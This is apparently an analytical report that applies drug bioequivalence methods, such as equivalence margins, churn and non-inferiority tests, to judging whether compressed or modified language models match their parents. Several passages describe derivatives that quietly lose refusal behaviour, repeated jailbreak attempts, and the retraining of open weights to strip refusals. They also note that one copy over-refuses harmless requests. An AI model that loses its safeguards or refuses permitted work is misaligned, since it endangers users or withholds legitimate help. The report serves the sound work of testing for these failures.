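Gaffney (2013) explains in *In Response to Bioequivalence Concerns, FDA Reissues Standards for Popular Antidepressant* that the FDA withdrew its old guidance for bupropion and stopped accepting tests of a lower strength as the basis for approving a higher one. Regulators still waive separate tests of the higher strength for many other drugs.

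The FDA detected the failure at the higher strength with a 24-person study, but the cause remains unclear. One theory was that the tablets' different release rates changed how the gut broke down the drug, which might have mattered more at 300 milligrams. Connarn, Flowers and colleagues tested this in healthy volunteers and found it unlikely (*Pharmacokinetics and pharmacogenomics of bupropion in three different formulations*, 2017).

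### Levothyrox: equivalent on average

The new version of Levothyrox passed a human study run by its maker. The drug contains levothyroxine, a synthetic form of a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid lack. It has a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that small changes in dose can have serious effects, so doctors use blood tests to adjust each patient's dose.

The French authorities were concerned that the old version didn't keep its strength well in storage. The manufacturer, Merck KGaA of Germany, replaced the lactose in the tablets with mannitol and citric acid and left the active ingredient unchanged. The new version went on sale in France in March 2017 and replaced the old one, so about 2.2 million patients had to switch within a few months.

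Before the launch, Merck compared the two versions in a crossover trial that 204 healthy volunteers completed. Each volunteer took a single 600-microgram dose of both versions, according to *Levothyroxine*, a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists. Average exposure was almost the same, and the 90% confidence interval fell within the stricter European limits of 90% to 111%.

By April 2018, 31,411 patients, or about 1.4% of those taking the new version, had reported side effects after switching. Investigators had thyroid test results from before and after the switch for 1,745 of them. Hormone levels were normal in 67% of this group, too low in 23% and too high in 10%.

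Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, argued that the trial had tested the wrong thing. It showed that the versions matched on average, but patients needed to know whether they could switch without a change in their own exposure to the drug. A doctor can adjust the dose of either version for a patient starting treatment, but a patient whose dose was already adjusted for the old version may need a different dose after switching.

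Concordet and colleagues used the trial's public raw data to divide each volunteer's exposure on the new version by their exposure on the old one. Healthy people make the hormone themselves, so under European rules analysts should subtract the level measured before the dose. The table gives the number of volunteers in each range, with and without this correction.

| New version ÷ old version | Own hormone subtracted | Own hormone included |
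|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.90 to 1.11 | 67 | 170 |
| 1.11 to 1.25 | 26 | 15 |
| Above 1.25 | 39 | 0 |

After the correction, only 67 volunteers (32.8%) fell within the limits. The average stayed close to 1 because 72 volunteers were below the limits and 65 were above them.

Without the correction, 83.3% fell within the limits. This figure reflects total exposure, which is what affects the patient. But a healthy thyroid probably makes less hormone when someone takes a large dose, which hides part of the difference between the versions. Patients with little or no thyroid function can't compensate this way, so Concordet and colleagues questioned whether healthy volunteers were the right people to test.

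Scientists from Merck disputed the analysis in a letter to the journal. The 32.8% figure does have a serious weakness, because absorption varies from dose to dose and the two results would differ even if both doses came from the same bottle. If the logarithm of absorption has a standard deviation of *s* from dose to dose, the logarithm of the ratio between two doses' absorption has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*.

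With the value of 0.22 used for the two generics in the previous section, only about 27% of people who took identical tablets twice would have ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. A value of about 0.18 would be enough to produce the 32.8% that Concordet and colleagues found. The trial's limits apply to the average, so most individual ratios should not be expected to fall inside them.

Researchers would have to give each volunteer each version at least twice to separate ordinary variation from a real difference in how some people respond. Merck's trial gave each version once, as European rules allow. Concordet and colleagues accepted that the trial wasn't designed for this question, and called their result a warning signal. In *Authors’ Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), their answer to the Merck letter, they maintained that an analysis based on individual bioequivalence could have shown whether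 absorption varied more with the new version. In *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al* (2019), they said they had never claimed to explain the patients' symptoms.

A real difference is possible, because mannitol draws water into the gut, which can affect the absorption of drugs that cross the gut wall poorly, as levothyroxine does. But this doesn't show that absorption changed in the people who reported side effects. A large 2019 study by the French health authorities found no increase in deaths or hospital stays after the switch, although patients saw doctors slightly more often.

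It is unclear from the evidence whether a minority of patients absorbed the new version differently. A trial that gave participants each version twice would have been a better test, and regulators could have asked for one before making more than two million people switch.

### Changes agreed in advance

A maker that expects to change a product can ask the regulator to approve the tests beforehand. The EU encourages this for drugs in its new guidelines, through post-approval change management protocols. The FDA applies a similar idea to medical devices that use AI, such as software that checks scans for signs of disease.

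Developers often want to retrain this kind of software as new data arrive, and a new application for each version would be slow. A law passed in December 2022 lets them include a predetermined change control plan in their application. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the developer can make the changes the plan covers without applying again.

Under the FDA's final guidance from December 2024, these plans should have three parts. The first describes each planned change in enough detail to test it. The second is a protocol that sets out where the new data will come from, how the developer will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will receive the update and learn what has changed. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

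Suppose a device helps radiologists spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the developer to retrain the model on images from more hospitals, as long as the new version finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one in a separate set of test images, with no more false alarms. The developer sets these requirements before retraining the model and can't release the new version under the plan if it fails to meet them.

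Changing the device to look for tumours, or to give results directly to patients, would alter its intended use and fall outside the plan, so the developer would normally need a new application. Rewriting the plan would usually require one too, so the developer can't relax a test after seeing the results.

US law also prevents planned changes to one device from gradually shifting the standard for others. Many device makers get clearance by showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare their product with the version the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan.

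## Can a derivative be shown to be equivalent to its parent?

A developer can show that a derivative is equivalent to its parent on a particular test, within a margin chosen in advance. For average scores on common benchmarks, this usually takes several hundred to a few thousand questions. Ruling out rare failures takes far more, and passing one test is no evidence about behaviour the test didn't cover.

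*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) evaluates compressed models with the two one-sided tests used to show that generic drugs are bioequivalent to the originals. It applies the tests to a difference in accuracy instead of a ratio of blood levels.

### Sixteen claims of equivalence

People who release compressed models often describe the loss of quality as negligible. Singh examined 16 such claims from method papers, model cards and software documentation. None came with a margin set in advance, so readers couldn't tell what result would have counted as a failure. Ten included no number, and the other six quoted a result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

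None of the 16 sources published the models' answers to individual questions on the tasks behind the claim, so outsiders couldn't rerun the comparison. Five also gave too little information for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough.

The claims may still be true. Singh judged the remaining 11 against a margin of 2 percentage points and found that ten had used enough questions, though their developers hadn't stated what they were testing for. The original GPTQ paper used 1,838 questions, short of an estimated requirement of 2,010, but that result depends on a figure Singh had to estimate.

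### Same score, different answers

Churn between a parent and its derivative is the share of test questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If 80 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 75 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but churn is 15.5%.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested compressed language models on seven tasks, using six quantization methods. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original models', but up to 13.6% of answers changed. They called these changed answers flips.

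Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues found that models give wrong answers with less confidence than right ones, so rounding changes the wrong ones more often. When they compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 13.2% of its wrong answers changed on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

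Suppose the original model answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. About 25 right answers would become wrong. About 66 wrong answers would also change, and if a third of them changed to the right option, 22 would become right. Accuracy would fall by 0.3 points, although 47 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Singh found the same pattern in public test records, using 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had answered correctly and 34 right that the original had missed.

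Better compression reduces churn, but it reduces the net change by about the same proportion. Median churn was 13.7% for volunteers' copies of models from around 2023, and 4.8% for one company's more recent copies of Llama 3.1. Only 17.2% of the comparisons in the newer group could establish equivalence within 2 points, and 6.1% showed a statistically significant difference. In most of the rest, the test was too small to show either.

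Equal accuracy only loosely limits churn. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models each score 60%, the share of questions both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In one of the paper's tests, Vicuna 7B and its 6-bit copy each scored 52%, but both were right on only 29.4% of questions, so on about 45% one was right and the other wrong.

That figure probably overstates the effect of compression. The questions had two options, so both models were close to guessing. Llama 3.2 3B's score on a science test also fell from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits, but hardly changed between 8 and 4 bits. A difference in how the researchers ran the originals and the compressed copies would explain this better than rounding.

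The scoring method alone can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Singh changed the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's replies, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. A fair comparison of a derivative with its parent therefore needs the same questions, settings and scoring for both.

### How many questions are enough?

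Give each question a score of −1 if only the parent gets it right, +1 if only the derivative does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the net change in accuracy. When gains and losses balance, the variance of the scores equals the churn, so more churn makes the average less certain. Singh calculates the number of questions needed as:

*n* = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × *d* / *m*²

- *n* is the number of questions, all of which both models must answer.
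- *d* is the churn, written as a fraction.
- *m* is the margin, also a fraction, so 2 percentage points is 0.02.
- 1.6449 limits the risk of wrongly passing a derivative to 5%.
- 0.8416 gives a derivative that truly matches its parent an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test.

In one experiment, Singh compared two 4-bit copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ. Their accuracy on GSM8K differed by 0.58 points, and churn was 17.66%. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.183 × 0.1766 / 0.0004, or 2,730 questions, but Singh used 1,000. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the requirement to about 10,920.

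The formula assumes a true difference of zero. If the derivative is really 1 point worse, the test has to distinguish a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss, which also takes about 10,920 questions. If it is 2 points worse, no number of questions is enough.

The formula also underestimates how many questions a two-sided equivalence test needs, because a derivative has to pass both one-sided tests. With the number of questions the formula gives, a derivative that exactly matches its parent has a 20% chance of failing each test, so it passes both only 60% of the time, not the 80% Singh describes. Replacing 0.8416 with 1.2816 cuts the chance of failing each test to 10%, which restores the intended 80% and raises the number of questions from 2,730 to about 3,780.

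The table shows both versions for a 2-point margin, using the typical churn Singh found on each benchmark. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Questions by Singh's formula | Questions for an 80% chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
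| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions, because the number required depends on churn, not difficulty. The formula requires 1,855 questions overall if a tester compares the models question by question, but about 7,700 if the tester treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples.

Singh proposes that developers declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, and report churn beside the net change. They would also compare the number of questions they used with the number required, and publish the individual answers. None of this takes many resources, since the answers to a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes.

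An equivalence result applies only to the file tested, even if other files were made with the same recipe. Singh compressed four models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five random draws of sample text, and tested the copies on two benchmarks. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, changing the draw alone could reverse which method scored higher.

### A one-sided test for refusals

A drug can do harm if too much or too little of it reaches the blood, so a generic has to be shown to produce blood levels neither much higher nor much lower than the original's. With harmful requests, the safety concern is that the derivative refuses less often than its parent. A non-inferiority test checks only whether any drop in the refusal rate is smaller than the margin, and Singh's formula gives the number of questions it needs.

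Suppose the developer in the homework example sets a margin of 2 points, then sends 1,000 harmful requests to both the 16-bit parent and the 4-bit file.

| | 4-bit file refuses | 4-bit file complies |
|---|---|---|
| Parent refuses | 920 | 30 |
| Parent complies | 20 | 30 |

The refusal rate falls from 95% to 94%, and churn is 5%. The largest loss compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is:

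0.01 + 1.6449 × √(0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0216

The limit is 2.16 points, so the file fails. It might still be acceptable, because the same proportions in a test of 2,000 requests would give a limit of 1.82 points, so the file would pass.

A model that refused everything would pass this test. The developer therefore needs a second test, on harmless requests, to check that the derivative doesn't refuse them much more often than its parent does. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, for example, complied with fewer jailbreak prompts but refused harmless ones more often.

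Random variation complicates the comparison between a derivative and its parent, because a model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* collected 20 replies to each prompt and sorted them into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. It called a prompt unstable if no group contained at least 16 of the replies.

A developer can allow for this by first comparing the parent with itself. If two runs of the parent differ on 4% of requests, most of a 5% churn between parent and derivative is ordinary variation. Collecting several replies to each request would also help show which requests the derivative handles differently, much as repeated doses of each version would have helped in the Levothyrox trial.

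### Who chooses the margin?

The margin should depend on the harm. A derivative that is 2 percentage points more likely to write an insulting poem may be acceptable, but the same increase for working biological weapon instructions would help two more people in every hundred who ask.

Clinical researchers use different margins for different outcomes. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam et al., 2026) lists three trials, with margins of 3.5 points for blood clots and deaths, 8 points for whether children with pneumonia needed more antibiotics, and 12 points for whether a drug combination suppressed HIV. Each trial's researchers had to justify their margin for the disease they were studying, and nobody has done comparable work for refusals.

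Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that fixed margins are often too hard to justify. They propose that researchers report the smallest margin the data support and let each user decide whether it is small enough. For the 4-bit file, that margin is about 2.2 points. The developers of a children's homework app and of a tool for professional chemists could then apply different limits to the same result.

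*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, already presents its results this way. Koobs and Koning cite critics who object that a derivative can't fail a test whose margin comes from its own data, and reply that a reliable upper limit is more useful than a pass or fail at an arbitrary margin.

Their approach suits the developer's report, but whoever decides whether to use the derivative still needs a limit chosen beforehand, because they may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever number comes out. *PRISM* (2026) shows how to report a result honestly when the limit was chosen late. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were in, and all five comparisons fell within it. The paper labels this finding exploratory because nobody had set the margin in advance or shown that 7 points was negligible.

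### Rare failures

A margin in percentage points can hide a large relative change when failures are rare. Müller and colleagues tested a detector of AI-generated speech made by Resemble AI, where three of the four authors work. It was 98.7% accurate for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% accurate for those from the west. The difference passed their test, which had a margin of 2 points, but the error rate was about three quarters higher for western speakers (2.3%) than for eastern speakers (1.3%).

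Averages can also hide a complete failure in a small category. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 harmful requests concern biological weapons, and the parent refuses all of them. If the derivative complies with all 30 and otherwise behaves the same, its overall refusal rate falls by 1 percentage point, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points.

A model that passes every trial may still have a nonzero failure rate. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass 300 independent trials about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, zero failures in *n* trials shows at the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

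Many refusal tests are much smaller. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used the same 100 prompts in English and Somali. When a model refused all 100, the paper gives a 95% interval of 96% to 100% for its refusal rate. A model that would comply with 1% of such requests has about a 37% chance of refusing all 100.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble what users will send. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests contain much less information than 3,000 separate requests. Attackers look for the prompts most likely to work, so a determined attacker's success rate can exceed a limit calculated from ordinary requests.

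Testing each type of harm separately avoids misleading averages, but it makes an equivalent derivative more likely to fail by chance. If such a derivative has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. With Singh's sample sizes and two-sided tests, its chance of passing each test is 60%, so it would almost never pass all ten.

To have an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, the derivative needs about a 98% chance of passing each one, if the results are independent. For one-sided tests, that takes a little over twice as many questions per test as an 80% chance on each would. The results for one model are likely to be related, which makes the problem somewhat less severe. The advantage of requiring a pass on all ten tests is that a derivative that is unacceptable on any one harm has at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

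### Measuring the distance between two models

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered the problem more broadly in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They describe two ways to measure how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's, meant to help decide when it should count as a new model.

One is to compare capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four cognitive domains, estimated from how difficult a question it can answer. The L1 distance adds up the differences between two profiles, ignoring their signs, and the maximum distance takes only the largest. The levels in this example are invented:

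| Model | Levels in the four domains | L1 distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 6, 5, 7, 4 | – | – |
| Copy A | 5, 4, 6, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Copy B | 6, 5, 4, 4 | 3 | 3 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because it counts every change and adds up over successive modifications. If one modification lowers a capability by 1 level and the next lowers it by 2 more, the distance from the original is 3. For safety, the largest change in any one capability may be a more useful measure, since a sharp rise in one dangerous capability matters more than small changes in several harmless ones.

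The other approach compares answers to individual questions, using a measure called chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA. Goel and colleagues introduced it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

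Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they give the same answer 90% of the time, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike churn, CAPA also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as a disagreement.

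The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. As a result, a model that is unsure of some answers scores below 1 even when compared with itself. A developer would therefore have to calculate the parent's score against itself before deciding whether a derivative's score was low.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles over CAPA because profiles better predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. CAPA compares individual answers, so its results depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses, and covering everything a general-purpose model can do would take an impractical number of questions.

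That is a good argument for using a profile to decide whether a derivative is broadly the same as its parent, but a profile can miss both churn and a loss of refusals. Singh's comparisons include many models that have the same accuracy but give different answers, and these could also have the same profile. Several of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies kept their quality but lost much of their refusal behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave it for future work.

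For refusals, individual answers are more informative. If the derivative complies with a request for weapon instructions that its parent refused, a user can exploit that failure even if the derivative now refuses a different request that the parent answered. A company could use profiles to check for changes in dangerous capabilities, and check refusals by comparing the two models' answers to each request in a fixed set of harmful requests.

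Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a threshold for either measure. They regard the choice of threshold as mainly a policy decision, which should draw on data they didn't have about how many modified models would fall on each side.

### New versions of a drug simulator

Certara has used bioequivalence limits to compare versions of its Simcyp Simulator, a computer model that predicts how the body handles drugs, including how one drug affects the blood levels of another. In July 2025, the European Medicines Agency adopted its *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025), which covers version 19. Certara had already released version 24 and was working on version 25, according to *Additional requests for qualification opinion* (2025), a document from the same review.

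The agency said a later version might not need a new justification of its assumptions if it complied with what the agency had qualified for version 19, but didn't specify how close the predictions had to be.

In *Assessing Cross-Version Simcyp Simulator Prediction Performance Using a Bioequivalence Framework*, Jamei, Brochot and colleagues proposed using bioequivalence tests to compare software versions. They ran the same simulated studies in versions 19 to 24, with 220 predictions of how much an interaction changes total exposure (AUC) and 159 of how much it changes the peak (Cmax). They applied two one-sided tests with the usual limits of 80% and 125%. The average predicted ratio for total exposure was 3.534 in version 19 and between 3.459 and 3.578 in the five later versions, all of which passed.

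AI developers could copy parts of this design. Every version received the same inputs, and Jamei and colleagues compared each one directly with version 19, so small changes couldn't build up unnoticed from one release to the next.

The choice of limits is harder to defend. Regulators adopted 80% to 125% as a judgement about patients' exposure to a drug, which doesn't make it the right tolerance for a simulator's average prediction. All the authors work for Certara, which benefits if later versions pass. An average over 220 predictions could also hide a serious error about one pair of drugs, just as an average refusal rate can hide a failure on one type of request. Because the test measures agreement with version 19, it could fail a new version for being more accurate.

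### Which derivatives need the full tests?

With so many derivatives appearing each day, a developer or hosting site might want a quick screen to decide which ones to test fully. The screen that Kadadekar proposes, which compares refusals before and after compression, is called the Refusal Template Stability Index. Copies that had lost refusals tended to use more varied openings and write longer refusals, so the index combines changes in four features:

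- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- the average length of a refusal

Kadadekar scaled each change from 0 to 1, where 1 was the largest change among the 45 compressed copies in the study. The index is a weighted average of the four scaled changes, with more weight on features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely. With equal weights, scaled changes of 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.02 would give an index of 0.08. An index below 0.10 counts as low risk, and 0.40 or more counts as high risk.

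The index flagged all ten copies with hidden losses of refusals, along with all the other AWQ and GPTQ copies. But with only ten such copies, the 95% interval for the share it would catch extends down to 72%. Counting different openings alone caught nine of the ten, so most of the benefit may come from that one simple feature.

The scaling makes the index hard to reuse. Because 1 stands for the largest change in the set, adding one badly damaged copy could lower the other copies' scores and move some of them into the low-risk group. Kadadekar warns that a low score doesn't certify that a copy is safe. The screen also needs the derivative's replies to harmful requests, so it mainly saves the work of labelling those replies and running the other safety tests.

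Another kind of screen doesn't use harmful requests. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares the probabilities that parent models and their altered copies give to each possible next word in the same text. The difference can be measured as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. If the parent gives "Sorry" 60% and "Sure" 40%, and the copy gives them 45% and 55%, the total variation is 0.15 and the most likely word has changed.

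Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely word changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. Developers more often report Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was harder to interpret because the number of changed words it implied varied fourfold between models and types of text.

Total variation could help a developer find the copies that differ most from their parent, but Felicio didn't test whether it predicts a loss of refusals. The measure counts changed words regardless of their consequences. If a copy begins a 200-word reply with "Sure" where its parent would have begun with "Sorry", that one change affects only 0.5% of the words, but the copy may go on to answer a request its parent would have refused.

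## Where does the comparison with drugs break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly because models have no single measurement equivalent to a drug's concentration in the blood. If a generic delivers the same amount of a drug to the blood at the same rate, it should match the original even in effects that nobody checks. A derivative model that matches its parent on one test may still differ on another. But setting an acceptable margin of difference in advance and comparing a copy directly with the original is in some ways easier with software than with tablets.

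*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that anyone deploying a modified model could first have to show that it does as well as the original on safety benchmarks, or that it meets an agreed standard. The paper compares this to the maker of a generic drug showing that the drug is equivalent to the original. If regulators approved models before release, a major modification could need a new approval, as a major change to a drug does.

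The history of drug regulation supports this caution about modified products. In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used widely to treat strep throat. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Since the active ingredient was already in wide use, the danger came from the change of form. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A developer who checks only that a compressed model still gives good answers could similarly miss a change in safety.

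### A separate curve for every prompt

Language models do have something similar to a drug's level in the blood, since everything a model writes depends on the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Suppose that the total variation between a parent's and a derivative's probabilities never exceeds ε, whatever the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. If the software picks words according to those probabilities, the chance of a harmful answer of up to *T* words can differ between the two models by at most:

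*T* × ε

For a 200-word answer and a margin of 2 percentage points, ε could be at most 0.0001. By the ratio Felicio found, a copy whose most likely word changes at 1% of positions has an average total variation of just under 0.01, nearly a hundred times that limit. Such a copy may still be safe, because the formula assumes the worst case, but its developer would have to test its safety directly.

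Even if a copy's average difference from the original were small enough, the guarantee wouldn't follow, because it has to hold for every prompt. Twelve to 18 blood samples are enough to trace the curve of drug concentration after one tablet. A model has, in effect, a separate curve for every prompt, and no test can cover them all.

The benchmark comparison that Williams and colleagues propose resembles a trial in patients more than a blood test. The FDA recommends such trials for some drugs that act before they reach the blood. Those trials include a placebo, and AI testers could add an equivalent by running the same prompts through a copy of the model known to have lost its refusals, such as Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. If a test can't distinguish that copy from the original, passing it is weak evidence that another copy has kept its refusals.

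Regulators also know far more about how drugs cause harm than about how AI does. *Certified Safe* points out that they can estimate drug risks from more than a century of recorded harms and near-harms, while AI has no comparable record. But the introduction to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who argues that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Requiring comparisons between models and their derivatives could likewise produce the missing data, such as how much harm follows from a given drop in refusals. That is a good reason to start collecting results, but a company that has to choose a margin today must do so without them.

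### Tablets that people try to crush

An attacker can try many prompts and needs only one to work, so a small average difference can matter a lot. Suppose the parent complies with 1% of attacks and the derivative with 2%. The derivative would probably pass a large enough test with a margin of 2 percentage points. But if an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% for the parent and 64% for the derivative.

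Some people crush or dissolve opioid painkillers to get a stronger effect, so manufacturers have developed tablets that are harder to tamper with. In 2017, the FDA advised makers of generic versions to show that their tablets resist abuse at least as well as the original. An AI developer could run a similar comparison by giving the same testers equal time to attack the parent and the derivative. The testers should be free to adapt their attacks to each model, because prompts written to defeat the parent may miss weaknesses that only the derivative has. Even then, the result wouldn't cover attacks that people invent later.

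A derivative of an open-weight model, such as a 4-bit copy that refuses less often, may give a determined attacker little extra help, because anyone can already retrain the parent to remove its refusals and then compress the result. The drop in refusals matters more for people who make no effort to defeat the safeguards, such as a pupil who asks the homework app about something dangerous. Average behaviour is therefore a better guide to the added risk from a compressed open-weight file than the example of 50 attempts suggests. It is less useful when the developer keeps the weights private and relies on refusals to stop attackers.

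For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues also draw on the chemical industry, where EU rules require suppliers of some ingredients for explosives to verify that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. A company that sells access to a model could vet customers in a similar way, but a volunteer who uploads a model file for anyone to download can't.

### Safe for which use?

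In 2026, the opinion piece *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objected that AI models "aren't pills designed and tested for a specific use". The same model might explain fractions, write code and discuss a user's symptoms. Doctors also use some drugs for several conditions, but a generic doesn't need a separate trial for each condition if it produces the same blood levels as the original. AI has no equivalent of this blood test, so open-ended use is harder to deal with.

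A company can reduce the problem by making a narrower safety claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. In one example, the claim is only that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources.

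The homework company could similarly claim that its 4-bit file is no less safe than the parent for pupils' questions in English, under the app's own instructions. It could test this with the questions pupils are likely to ask, including harmful ones. It would have to test again if it let the app search the web. The volunteer can't make such a narrow claim, because anyone can use the volunteer's file for any purpose. This fits the AI Now Institute's (2024) suggestion that FDA-style rules may suit some parts of the AI supply chain better than others.

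### Can anyone test 200 derivatives a day?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell considered whether approval before sale would suit advanced AI. According to *Certified Safe*, they doubted that regulators could turn unfamiliar risks into a complete list of requirements or rely on companies' test data, and warned that there could be too many firms to oversee. But they also argued that approval encourages firms to test more. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have good reason to maintain good relations with the regulator.

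*Certified Safe* replies that few firms can afford to train the most advanced models, and cites a forecast that training one could cost $1 billion by 2027. That may be a good answer for parent models, but not for derivatives, which a volunteer can make at home for almost nothing. The volunteer also has no future approvals to lose, and so has much less incentive to behave well.

The number of derivatives isn't a good enough reason to leave the popular ones untested, because testing can take little server time. Suppose a server running a small model writes 1,000 words per second. It could produce 3,000 answers of 200 words in 10 minutes, and the parent would need to answer the same prompts only once. Testing 200 new Qwen derivatives would then take about 33 hours of server time, so two servers could finish in a day. Larger models would take longer, and people would have to check some of the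 AI judge's labels.

### Equivalent to what?

A derivative can match its parent and still be unsafe. If the parent refuses only 60% of harmful requests, a copy that refuses 59% may pass an equivalence test, but neither is safe enough for a children's app. The maker of a generic drug compares it with a drug that regulators have already approved on the basis of clinical trials. Most parent models have no such approval, and many of their model cards don't even describe a test procedure.

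Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in their review of 112 studies of safety cases and related methods. Authors often argued that a system was no worse than another without establishing how well anyone had tested the other system, or how large a difference would be acceptable.

Their case study has a similar problem. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people reviewing bids for public contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, the reviews were inconsistent 3.0% of the time with two humans and 2.8% with one human and the model. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was no worse, using a margin of 5 percentage points. With that margin, they could have reached the same conclusion even if inconsistency had risen from 3% to almost 8%. These rates also don't show whether the reviews were accurate, because two reviewers can agree on a bad score, and nobody knew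 the correct scores.

The proposal from Williams and colleagues offers a partial remedy by letting a modifier meet an agreed standard instead of matching the original. A stricter rule would require the derivative both to be worse than its parent by no more than the margin and to refuse at least a minimum share of harmful requests. The minimum would matter most when the parent was poor or its developer had barely tested it.

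### Where software is easier to compare

Two batches of tablets are never exactly alike, but anyone can copy a model file perfectly and use its hash to confirm that it is the one the developer tested. A tester can also give both versions of a model exactly the same inputs, without having to account for differences between patients or wait for the first dose to wear off. It is also easy to repeat the test and collect 20 answers to every prompt from each version, while the Levothyrox trial gave each volunteer each version of the drug only once.

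AI tests also don't put volunteers at risk, so they don't need a waiver like the one for 300-milligram bupropion. Testers can run the most dangerous prompts directly, as long as they keep the answers secure. According to *Certified Safe*, most model tests are much faster than clinical trials once they are set up. With an open-weight model, outsiders can repeat the whole comparison.

These advantages are smaller for hosted models. *Certified Safe* warns that a company could get approval for one model and then serve another, possibly a derivative of it.

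Perfect copying also makes mistakes harder to undo. In 1937, the FDA used nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons of the toxic liquid. A hosting site can delete an unsafe file, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

### Would there be an approved original?

The drug comparison works best if a regulator has approved the parent model, and people disagree about whether regulators should do this. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said the Trump administration was considering something similar.

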